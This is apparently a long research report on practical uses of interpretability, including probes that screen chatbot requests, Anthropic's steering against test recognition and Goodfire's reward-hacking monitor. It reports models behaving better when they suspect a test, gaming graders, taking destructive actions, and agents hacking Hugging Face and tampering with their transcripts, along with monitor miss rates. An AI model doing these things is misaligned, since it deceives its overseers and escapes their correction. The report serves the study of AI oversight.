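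A clinical case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), shows why it is hard to specify a useful explanation in advance. The developers learned little about what explanations clinicians needed until the clinicians had used the system. Each new version then led to new questions, and the developers worked out what to explain by watching how the clinicians reacted. This is only one case, and an earlier study by Obaidi and colleagues found that interviews were the most efficient way to identify such needs, though it did not test observation. Still, if clinicians can't easily describe the explanation they need before using a system, legislators will find it even harder, so developers may have to work with users to make a legally required explanation useful.

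### Complying without understanding

The main reason to doubt that the law creates demand is that companies have easier ways to comply. A lender can keep its scorecard and find its reasons by subtraction. Half of the people Habiba and colleagues interviewed said that making a system more explainable could make it less accurate, and one said, "we have to scale down to make it explainable." If companies respond to the law by choosing simpler models, the law could reduce demand for explanation tools.

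Other companies might comply mainly through paperwork. A developer could respond to Article 13 with a long instruction manual, and a US bank could check a model by comparing it with another instead of explaining it. SHAP charts can also become paperwork if nobody reads them. Deng and colleagues warn against regulation that rewards following procedures over real accountability.

A more serious problem is that a company could give plausible reasons that don't reflect what the model did. Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Habiba and colleagues report that Krishna and colleagues studied this problem by interviewing 25 data scientists. A lender could try several methods and send the applicant the reasons that sound most reasonable. If those reasons were inaccurate, the lender would be violating Regulation B, but the applicant would be unlikely to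 find out because they can't run the model.

Lenders had trouble giving accurate reasons even before they used AI. An undated trade article, BankersOnline's *ACTION AUDIT*, describes loan officers who "know" that someone isn't creditworthy and have to work out why afterward. SHAP could improve on this, because it at least starts from the model's behavior.

Companies also have reasons to reveal less than they know. Nine of the 14 people in Habiba and colleagues' study saw a conflict between explaining a system and keeping it secure or private. One gave the example of software that detects car insurance fraud, where fraudsters could use a detailed explanation to avoid getting caught.

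The evidence suggests that the law creates some demand for explanations. Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, whatever tools are available, so a lender that uses a complex model needs some way to find those reasons. Feature attribution is a natural choice, and Habiba and colleagues found people who used it partly for legal reasons. But the skeptics are right that none of these rules requires a company to use an explanation tool when a simpler model or another kind of check would do. There is also little evidence that the rules lead anyone to understand a model better.

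Regulators could test the letters that lenders already send. They could take a sample of refused applications, improve the factors the letters gave as reasons, and rerun the lender's model. If the scores barely changed, the letters probably didn't give the real reasons.

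## How do AI developers use interpretability on their own models?

AI developers use interpretability mainly to catch dangerous requests and to examine new models before release. Google and Anthropic both use probes to screen messages to their chatbots, because a probe needs almost no computation compared with a second language model that reads every message. Anthropic also studies the internals of its new models, largely to find out whether they behave well only because they recognize a test. This work has produced some worrying results, but there doesn't seem to be a published case of one stopping a release.

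### How a probe screens requests to Gemini

Gemini receives many questions about computer security. Most come from people who want to protect a system or understand an attack, but a few come from people who want to carry one out. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this training isn't reliable enough on its own, so they also monitor what users ask. They can have another language model judge each request, but if that model is as capable as the chatbot, it could double the running costs.

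In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a cheaper way. When Gemini reads a request, it splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of activations for each one. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which gives every token a score. The simplest version then averages the scores:

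$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x<sub>j</sub>* is the list of activations for token *j*, and *w* is the list of weights learned in training. The software adds a constant to *f*, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that number is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

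The probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already produced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Processing the same token with the 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

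### Why long requests broke earlier probes

Averaging works well for a short question, but Gemini accepts requests of about a million tokens, enough for several large software projects. Suppose harmful tokens score 10, harmless ones score −1, and a request contains 20 harmful tokens. If the request has 40 tokens, the average is 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. If it has 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, nearly the same as a harmless request's.

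An earlier design dealt with this by using the highest value of a moving average of the scores. This finds a harmful passage wherever it is, but in a very long request, harmless text has hundreds of thousands of chances to score highly by accident. The DeepMind researchers tested both designs on very long requests, along with a new design of their own and a version of Gemini instructed to act as a classifier.

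| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| New probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe missed nearly every attack. The second would have flagged about one in seven programmers who pasted in a large amount of ordinary code. The new probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage can therefore stand out in a request of any length, and one odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

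The researchers trained this probe only on short requests. They also trained an older design on long ones, which gave slightly better results overall but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. In another experiment, they had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. The best performed about as well as the researchers' own design.

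### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A developer can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade by setting two thresholds for the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model for a decision. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model, which raises the cost.

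Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, give a simple formula for the average cost per request:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{probe}} + f \times C_{\text{model}}$$

In this formula, *f* is the share of harmless requests that go on to the second stage. Harmful requests are so rare that they barely affect the total.

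Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, and checking one with a language model costs a tenth of a cent. Checking them all would cost $1,000 a day. A probe that is 10,000 times cheaper would check them all for 10 cents. If the probe sent 2% of requests to the language model, those checks would add $20, for a total of $20.10, or about one-fiftieth of the cost of using the language model alone. If it sent 8%, the total would be $80.10, or about one-twelfth.

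Kramár and colleagues report results for three setups. Their probe alone was over 10,000 times cheaper than the language models, with an overall error of 2.6% against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade, in which the probe passes some cases to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. In another cascade, the probe sent 8% of cases to Flash, and the error was lower than either achieved alone. The error estimates are uncertain enough that the ranking by error could change, but the differences in cost are far too large to be noise.

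In calculating the 2.6% error, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If 100 of a chatbot's million daily requests were attacks, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The new probe missed far more than 2.6% of attacks: 9% of short ones, 26% of those that developed over several messages, and 42% of those in a set of deliberately disguised ones. Flash did better on the last two groups, missing 14% and 21%. The researchers acknowledge that neither probes nor language models are close to stopping determined attackers.

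These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The published tests covered only users' requests, so they don't show how well a probe would catch a harmful answer while Gemini was writing it.

### Probes in Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic has published more about what happens after a probe flags a possible problem. Its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from written rules, are designed mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version used separate language models to read requests and replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%.

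The 2025 study tested whether probes could do this with less compute. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, and the least compute-intensive of them added almost no compute. The researchers had not tested the probes against people trying to fool them. They warned that probes could be less robust against such attacks, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

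By early 2026, Anthropic had a production system with a probe as its first stage. The probe reads activations from every layer and updates its score while Claude writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then bases the final decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In the Google cascade, by contrast, a high enough probe score is sufficient to flag a request without a second check.

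Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of what the probe flagged was not refused. The system is designed to tolerate an oversensitive probe, because a false alarm uses only a little computing time and users never notice it.

Cunningham and colleagues call the December trial a "shadow deployment," which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it, so the 500 refusals may be ones the system would have made. But they also state that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic describes the month simply as deployment. If the system does act on real traffic, this is one of the clearest cases of an interpretability method reaching the last stage of adoption, because the probe's score helps determine whether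 a user gets an answer.

The system also held up better than its predecessors against people trying to break it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a single approach that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. An earlier version had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times as many per attempt. Part of the improvement probably comes from combining the probe with a separate classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, and together they did better than two separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

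Anthropic still relies on safety classifiers in its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and that an older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. It is unclear how much of this blocking the probes do.

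Simple methods that don't use interpretability are an alternative to probes for a low-compute first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has also used a two-stage system, but its first stage is a small classifier that checks a message's topic, such as whether it is about biology. A classifier that uses more compute then examines the messages on sensitive topics.

### Why a good probe can still make a bad alarm

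Other companies may find it harder to copy these systems than the results suggest. Researchers often judge a probe by how reliably it scores harmful cases higher than harmless ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe can do well on this measure and still be useless as an alarm.

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, tested a probe on a small AI agent that attackers were trying to hijack. Given one harmful and one harmless attempt, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 92% of the time. But at a threshold meant to cause false alarms in no more than 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. A threshold meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases caused them in nearly 19%. The study had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned for, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the probe was much better at ranking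 cases than at raising useful alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem when an agent takes many steps to finish a task. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each independent check, the chance of at least one in ten checks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A developer who tested the probe one step at a time would badly underestimate how often it interrupted people's work.

Setting the threshold also requires data. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score in a sample of safe tasks, and wants to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future safe tasks will exceed it. The sample must contain at least 59 independent tasks, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 5%, and the future tasks must resemble the sample. Google and Anthropic have plenty of real traffic to sample, while a small company with a new agent may have very little.

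### Looking for signs that a model recognizes a test

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations, such as one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognizes the situation as a test, its good behavior may not carry over to real use. The model's output sometimes mentions that the situation could be a test, but the model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Developers can use interpretability to look for this unmentioned recognition in the model's activations.

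Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to use interpretability on its own model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 invented situations designed to tempt it, but it said more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

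The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. Several features that had become more active on the tests related to fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and made-up terms, and another to text that seemed machine-generated. The activations had changed very little on ordinary documents.

Anthropic also used a technique from researchers at Goodfire to exaggerate the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. To choose its next token, a language model gives each possible token a score. The technique adds a multiple of the difference between the new and old models' scores to the new model's scores. The exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 said more often that it was being tested, and sometimes said so earlier in its response.

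These comparisons show that signs of test recognition grew during training, but not that they affected the model's behavior. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the tests again while pushing the model's activations away from each of 14 directions associated with test recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four were differences in activations between pairs of prompts, such as one stating that the AI was being tested and one stating that it was in a normal conversation.

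In every case, the model less often mentioned that it was being tested. In some cases it also began to misbehave, in up to 8% or 9% of situations. When the researchers steered with ten random features instead, the model never misbehaved, so general damage from steering probably doesn't explain the misbehavior. Even at its highest rate, the steered model misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4 without steering, which did so about 11% of the time.

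The result suggests that recognizing tests made Sonnet 4.5 behave somewhat better, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic suggests that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning in at least one example, where it deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The features may also represent more than tests. The one for fake content also made words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make a model less alert to wrongdoing in general. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that test recognition influenced "some" of the behavior relevant to safety, even when the model didn't mention it.

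### What Anthropic has found in later models

Anthropic has continued this work in 2026, and its newer models seem to recognize tests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers measuring test recognition and steering against it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of outside notes on the card, the analysis found internal signs of test recognition in about 29% of the transcripts examined. Steering against it made the model more willing to help with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still behaved better than the unsteered versions of two earlier Claude models.

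The same kind of experiment gave a less reassuring result for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later that month. In an ordinary audit, the model mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of transcripts. But when researchers suppressed the internal signs that it recognized a test, its deceptive behavior increased more than earlier models' did, according to a summary by the technology site allthings.how. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving the question.

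*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of the report on the next Opus model, argues that Anthropic was still underestimating test recognition. It adds that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they might agree with one another because they share blind spots. The critique concludes that some of Anthropic's judgments were too confident, not that the model was unsafe.

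In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that it had so far seen only modest effects on behavior. The same month, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware" that these actions were transgressive. This is useful because a model that doesn't represent an action as wrong may need different training from one that does and goes ahead anyway. However, the finding doesn't show that the model used this information.

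Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 was thinking about how its work would be graded. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that summarized the system card, reports unspoken signs of this in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk. In 6% of episodes, the model was trying to exploit the grader. The effects appeared mostly in how the model presented its work, such as extra hedging, rather than in the code. Someone reading only the model's written output would have missed most of these cases.

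Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and share the same underlying model. Their outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and interpretability research. Interpretability is becoming more valuable as ordinary tests become less reliable.

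### Has any of this changed a release decision?

The published record contains several findings that could have led Anthropic to delay a model, but no clear case in which one did. In the closest case, Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a troubling result, disclosed it and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the experiment involved altering the model in a way that no customer could.

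In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low." It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents influenced the assessment more than what researchers had found in the models' activations.

Interpretability could still have influenced these decisions by reassuring Anthropic. A steered Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the previous model, which was a reason to go ahead. If the steered model had misbehaved half the time, Anthropic might have waited. Outsiders can't easily tell what result would have been bad enough to make it wait. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asks what results from Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests would have changed the company's mind.

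Decisions about internal use may matter as much as decisions about public release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most concerning behavior appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored that wider use. A day was too short to reproduce the long tasks that worried the company most, so better interpretability tools alone would probably not have been enough to catch the behavior during the review.

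### Which methods have become routine

Probes are the clearest case of routine use, because Google and Anthropic run them on real traffic. Developers use them to answer a narrow question and can measure how often the answer is wrong. Probes also replace something developers would otherwise pay for, so the savings are easy to calculate.

Steering has become a regular part of Anthropic's audits, but its use in products is less settled. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to use steering to make the model less helpful with some requests about developing advanced AI models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said in the system card that it would not tell the affected users. After strong objections, it changed the policy within 48 hours, and an older model now visibly takes over instead. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card*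 (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Critics objected to Anthropic secretly weakening the answers, which doesn't show that steering failed technically.

Developers use sparse autoencoders mostly to decide what to investigate. *Section 4b*, another part of the outside notes on Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic used one to search transcripts from the model's training. An automated system sampled transcripts, picked out those where features for concepts such as deception or distress were unusually active, grouped them, and then filtered them for concerning behavior. The tool is in regular use inside a company here, but the features only narrow the search, and someone still has to work out what happened in each transcript. Google DeepMind has scaled back its own research on sparse autoencoders.

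OpenAI has also used interpretability tools to diagnose bad behavior. In 2025, its researchers studied why GPT-4o began to misbehave widely after they trained it on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature associated with toxic characters, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misbehavior. The feature is a plausible cause of the misbehavior and a possible warning sign to look for in other models. Investigations like this one need experts to interpret the findings, so they are much harder to run on every model and every conversation than a probe that screens messages, which can work without anyone knowing why.

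## Do companies pay for interpretability products?

Some companies use commercial interpretability products, but there is little public evidence of how much they pay or whether they keep paying. Most of that evidence concerns Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026. Its clearest commercial case is the Japanese company Rakuten, which put Goodfire's probes into production to detect personal data. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and later agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work on OpenAI's internal models.

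### The first attempts

In 2023, a researcher with a PhD in robotics spent about three months exploring whether to sell mechanistic interpretability as a service. They pitched to a venture capital firm, interviewed with startup programs such as Y Combinator, talked to potential users and cofounders, and ran into five obstacles.

The biggest problem was that the methods weren't ready. The researcher had just spent 24 days working out how a one-layer network sorted its inputs into two categories, and had moved on to a one-layer language model, which was harder. Companies were using models with dozens of layers. The venture firm and Y Combinator both replied that the ideas weren't far enough along.

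It was also hard to find a first customer. Some people thought interpretability would be nice to have, but a company that gets a bad answer from a chatbot can often run the chatbot again and have a person check the result. The researcher thought the ideal customer might be a government, or might not exist until an AI model did something really bad. The other two obstacles were that the researcher hadn't found a suitable cofounder and wasn't sure that running a company would be more useful than doing research.

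Leap Labs, a startup founded the same year, looked for customers elsewhere. Its founders expected regulation to create some demand, and they also wanted to apply interpretability to narrow scientific models. A model trained on a large dataset may pick up patterns that people have missed, and interpretability could make those patterns readable to scientists. One skeptic replied that there were hardly any examples of useful scientific knowledge gained this way. By 2025, Leap Labs' main product was the Discovery Engine, which trains models on a research team's data and reports the patterns the models find. Customers pay for the scientific findings, which interpretability helps produce.

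### The older vendors moved into monitoring

Fiddler, Arthur and TruEra were selling software to explain and monitor predictive models before either of these attempts. All three came to emphasize monitoring, which means tracking a model's errors, costs and incoming data after launch. Snowflake, a large data-storage company, bought TruEra in 2024. By 2025, Fiddler and Arthur were mainly marketing tools for watching and controlling chatbots and AI agents, with explanations as one feature among many.

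Two similar companies, Arize and Galileo, had also changed owners by September 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. These deals show that monitoring software is worth buying. They are weak evidence of demand for interpretability, because a customer that wants an alert when a chatbot starts giving wrong answers may not care why the answers are wrong.

### How Goodfire's product changed

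Goodfire raised its first $7 million in August 2024. Its announcement on Business Wire, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*, described a planned product for developers who build on generative models. The product would show them what was happening inside a model and let them edit its behavior with less retraining and less trial and error in wording prompts. One founder, Tom McGrath, had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, and the other two came from a recruiting startup.

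In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted mechanistic interpretability API (a service that other companies' software can call over the internet). Goodfire ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and had already trained a sparse autoencoder on it, so the developer of a recipe chatbot, for instance, could look up a feature for formal language and turn it down without training anything. A month later, Goodfire released for free its autoencoders for this model and a smaller Llama model. A developer with suitable hardware could then do much of the same work without Ember, which mostly saved customers the trouble of running the models and autoencoders themselves.

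By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for many kinds of AI model. That month it raised another $50 million, which it planned to spend on research and on developing Ember with customers. In February 2026 it raised $150 million more at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The headline of its PR Newswire release, *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*, presented interpretability as a way to design models.

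Ember is no longer Goodfire's main product. The company is folding that work into a platform called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences and robotics, according to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a profile in a directory of software services. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, describes Silico as a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month.

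Balsam described a mistake that such work can fix. Language models consistently say yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. Its activation rose with the number of drinks, but not by enough. Turning it up corrected the answer without affecting other behavior. Balsam cautioned that finding the parts of a network is the easier half of the job, because a network resembles old software in which some parts interact when they shouldn't and others don't interact when they should.

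Ember was for developers who wanted to adjust a model someone else had trained. Silico is more useful to teams that train or substantially change their own models. There are fewer of these teams, but they have more to gain. Goodfire may have found that Ember's users weren't willing to pay enough, or its researchers may have developed better methods for the teams Silico serves.

A thousand subscribers at Goodfire's price of $1,000 a month would bring in $12 million a year, or 8% of what the company raised in February 2026. To justify its valuation, Goodfire probably needs many more subscribers than that, or a few large customers who pay far more.

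### What Rakuten and the scientific partners got

Rakuten, which runs a large online shopping business, wanted to detect personal data such as names and addresses in messages to its AI systems. Goodfire built probes to do this, so Rakuten didn't need a second language model to read every message. Goodfire published an account of the deployment in October 2025.

Goodfire couldn't train its probes on Rakuten's real messages because they contained the private data Rakuten was trying to protect. Its staff told Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, that they trained the probes on invented messages instead, and that the probes then had to work on real ones in both English and Japanese. Probes trained this way can easily learn patterns that real messages don't share. If most of the invented addresses follow a neat format, for example, the probes may miss an address that a customer types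 in a hurry.

The probes that worked best took a sparse autoencoder's features as input instead of the raw activations. Goodfire found that they did better than the alternatives when trained on synthetic data and tested on real data, in languages other than English, and when some training examples were mislabeled. They also cost 10 to 500 times less than common ways of using a language model as a judge.

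These results matter partly because other researchers had found sparse autoencoders disappointing for this kind of task. Goodfire argued that the earlier tests were too tidy, with well-labeled examples and test data that closely resembled the training data. This is plausible because a feature that represents addresses in general may depend less on the format of the invented examples. But Goodfire built the probes and reported the results itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

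Rakuten is the best public example of a company using a commercial interpretability product on real work. It used probes for an ordinary business problem, and they replaced something it would otherwise have had to pay for. It isn't public how much Rakuten paid or whether it has renewed the arrangement.

In Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Arc Institute cofounder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model, and speeding up its research. His praise is more informative than that of the investors in the same article because the Arc Institute had used the tools. The article calls the institute an early collaborator, which leaves open whether it paid. Goodfire also stood to gain from the partnership because it could demonstrate its methods on a well-known scientific model.

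Goodfire has since announced collaborations on genomic medicine and, with Radical AI, on new materials. In January 2026 it published work on a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, and in April it published predictions, with explanations, for 4.2 million genetic variants. Leap Labs' skeptic couldn't find examples like these in 2023. A biomarker has to be confirmed in new groups of patients before doctors can use it, so it may be years before anyone can judge how much the Alzheimer's work was worth to a paying customer.

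Goodfire listed 15 pieces of applied research between September 2024 and June 2026, and only two have an outside organization in the title (Rakuten and the Arc Institute). Many of the others are about language models in general. Goodfire may have customers it can't name, but its public record is mostly that of a research lab.

### OpenAI became interested after its agents caused a breach

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The incident was close to what the 2023 researcher had expected might lead a company to buy interpretability products.

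That summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand this and other breaches, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, or working together in some other way. The companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's leaders thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

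A price that high doesn't necessarily reflect demand for Silico. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A buyer might pay a lot to hire a few researchers and keep them away from competitors, even if it planned to stop selling the product.

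OpenAI has a smaller arrangement with Goodfire. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations taking part. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor training, investigate unwanted behavior and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

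Critics dispute that the arrangement is an independent assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest of the four, promising "deep access" without defining it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If it is, it's a poor way to hold OpenAI to account but a good sign for Goodfire's business, because OpenAI has chosen Goodfire's tools to help fix models under development.

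This example calls for caution because OpenAI had political as well as technical reasons to bring in outsiders, having agreed with the White House to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. It is also unclear how much OpenAI is paying, if anything.

### The October 2026 monitor and its false alarms

Goodfire's research from September 2026 is about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent might find the answer key or change the tests so that its broken program passes. If the developers don't notice, they will reward the agent for this and teach it to cheat.

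The researchers tested three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The rates may be high partly because they counted some fairly mild behavior as reward hacking, such as reasoning about hidden tests or reproducing a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently.

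The researchers looked for an internal sign of cheating by writing simple code examples and comparing the average activations for those with and without cheating. They then searched ordinary web text for passages that produced the same pattern. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another was about a program that secretly hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the pattern represents something like gaming a test. Probes for this pattern also caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning.

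In October 2026, Goodfire launched a probe-based monitoring system on Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Baseten already computes the activations when it runs a customer's model, so the customer doesn't need to build its own system to collect them.

The monitor catches 94% of bad sessions and gives false alarms on 8.7% of harmless ones according to some accounts, and 93% and 5.5% according to others. These figures could both be right if they come from different models or test sets, or from one probe with two alarm thresholds. A company considering the monitor would need to know which explanation is correct, and whether the rates apply to whole sessions or to each step an agent takes.

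Even if these rates apply to whole sessions, the monitor's usefulness depends on how common bad sessions are. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and 1 in 1,000 is bad. The monitor catches 94 of the 100 bad sessions, but it also gives false alarms on 8.7% of the other 99,900, or about 8,691. Only about 1 in 93 of the 8,785 alarms is real. If an employee took five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take more than 700 hours.

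| Accuracy | Share of sessions that are bad | Alarms per 100,000 sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% caught, 8.7% false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 8,785 | 1.1% |
| 93% caught, 5.5% false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 5,588 | 1.7% |
| 94% caught, 8.7% false alarms | 1 in 2 | 51,350 | 92% |
| 93% caught, 5.5% false alarms | 1 in 2 | 49,250 | 94% |

The share of alarms that are real depends far more on how common cheating is than on which of the two reported accuracies is used. If half of all sessions are bad, as in the best of Goodfire's benchmark results, more than nine in ten alarms are real. The monitor could therefore be very useful to a developer who wants to find the training tasks that encourage cheating. For a company whose agents rarely misbehave, almost all the alarms would be false.

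Such a company could still use the monitor to decide which sessions a language model should read, much as Google and Anthropic do with their own probes. The language model would read 8,785 sessions instead of 100,000, at about one-eleventh of the cost. To act on the alarms directly, for example by stopping an agent automatically, the company would need far fewer false ones. If 1 session in 1,000 is bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 8.7% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

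Security companies care about this too. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* lists requirements for a monitor, including detecting a destructive action before it happens and keeping false alarms rare enough not to disrupt an agent's normal work.

### Customers can buy monitors that only read text

Goodfire also competes with monitors that don't use interpretability. Inc. Russia reports that Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with monitoring AI agents, and the startups Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, launched a monitor called Watcher. It checks what a coding agent is about to do, such as delete a file, and can block the action or ask a person to approve it.

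Watcher works with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that use those agents can't attach a probe, because they have no access to the models' activations. Goodfire can therefore sell probes only to businesses that run open-weight models or their own, and to AI developers, who can also build probes in-house, as Google and Anthropic do.

Goodfire's main argument against text monitors is that activations are harder to fake than words or actions. This is an advantage if models try to hide what they are doing, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident when they tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed the year's incidents closely, warns that a model may suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. But he prefers detailed logs of network activity, analyzed with traditional methods.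 Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company called Embroidery, considers a model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble. The Hugging Face agents wrote down plans to manipulate evidence, so someone reading their reasoning could have caught them.

Established software companies have also started to offer interpretability tools. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, released one called Kiji Inspector in March 2026. Such a tool can make a company's main product more attractive, so the company could keep offering it even if no one paid for it separately.

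### What Goodfire's funding shows

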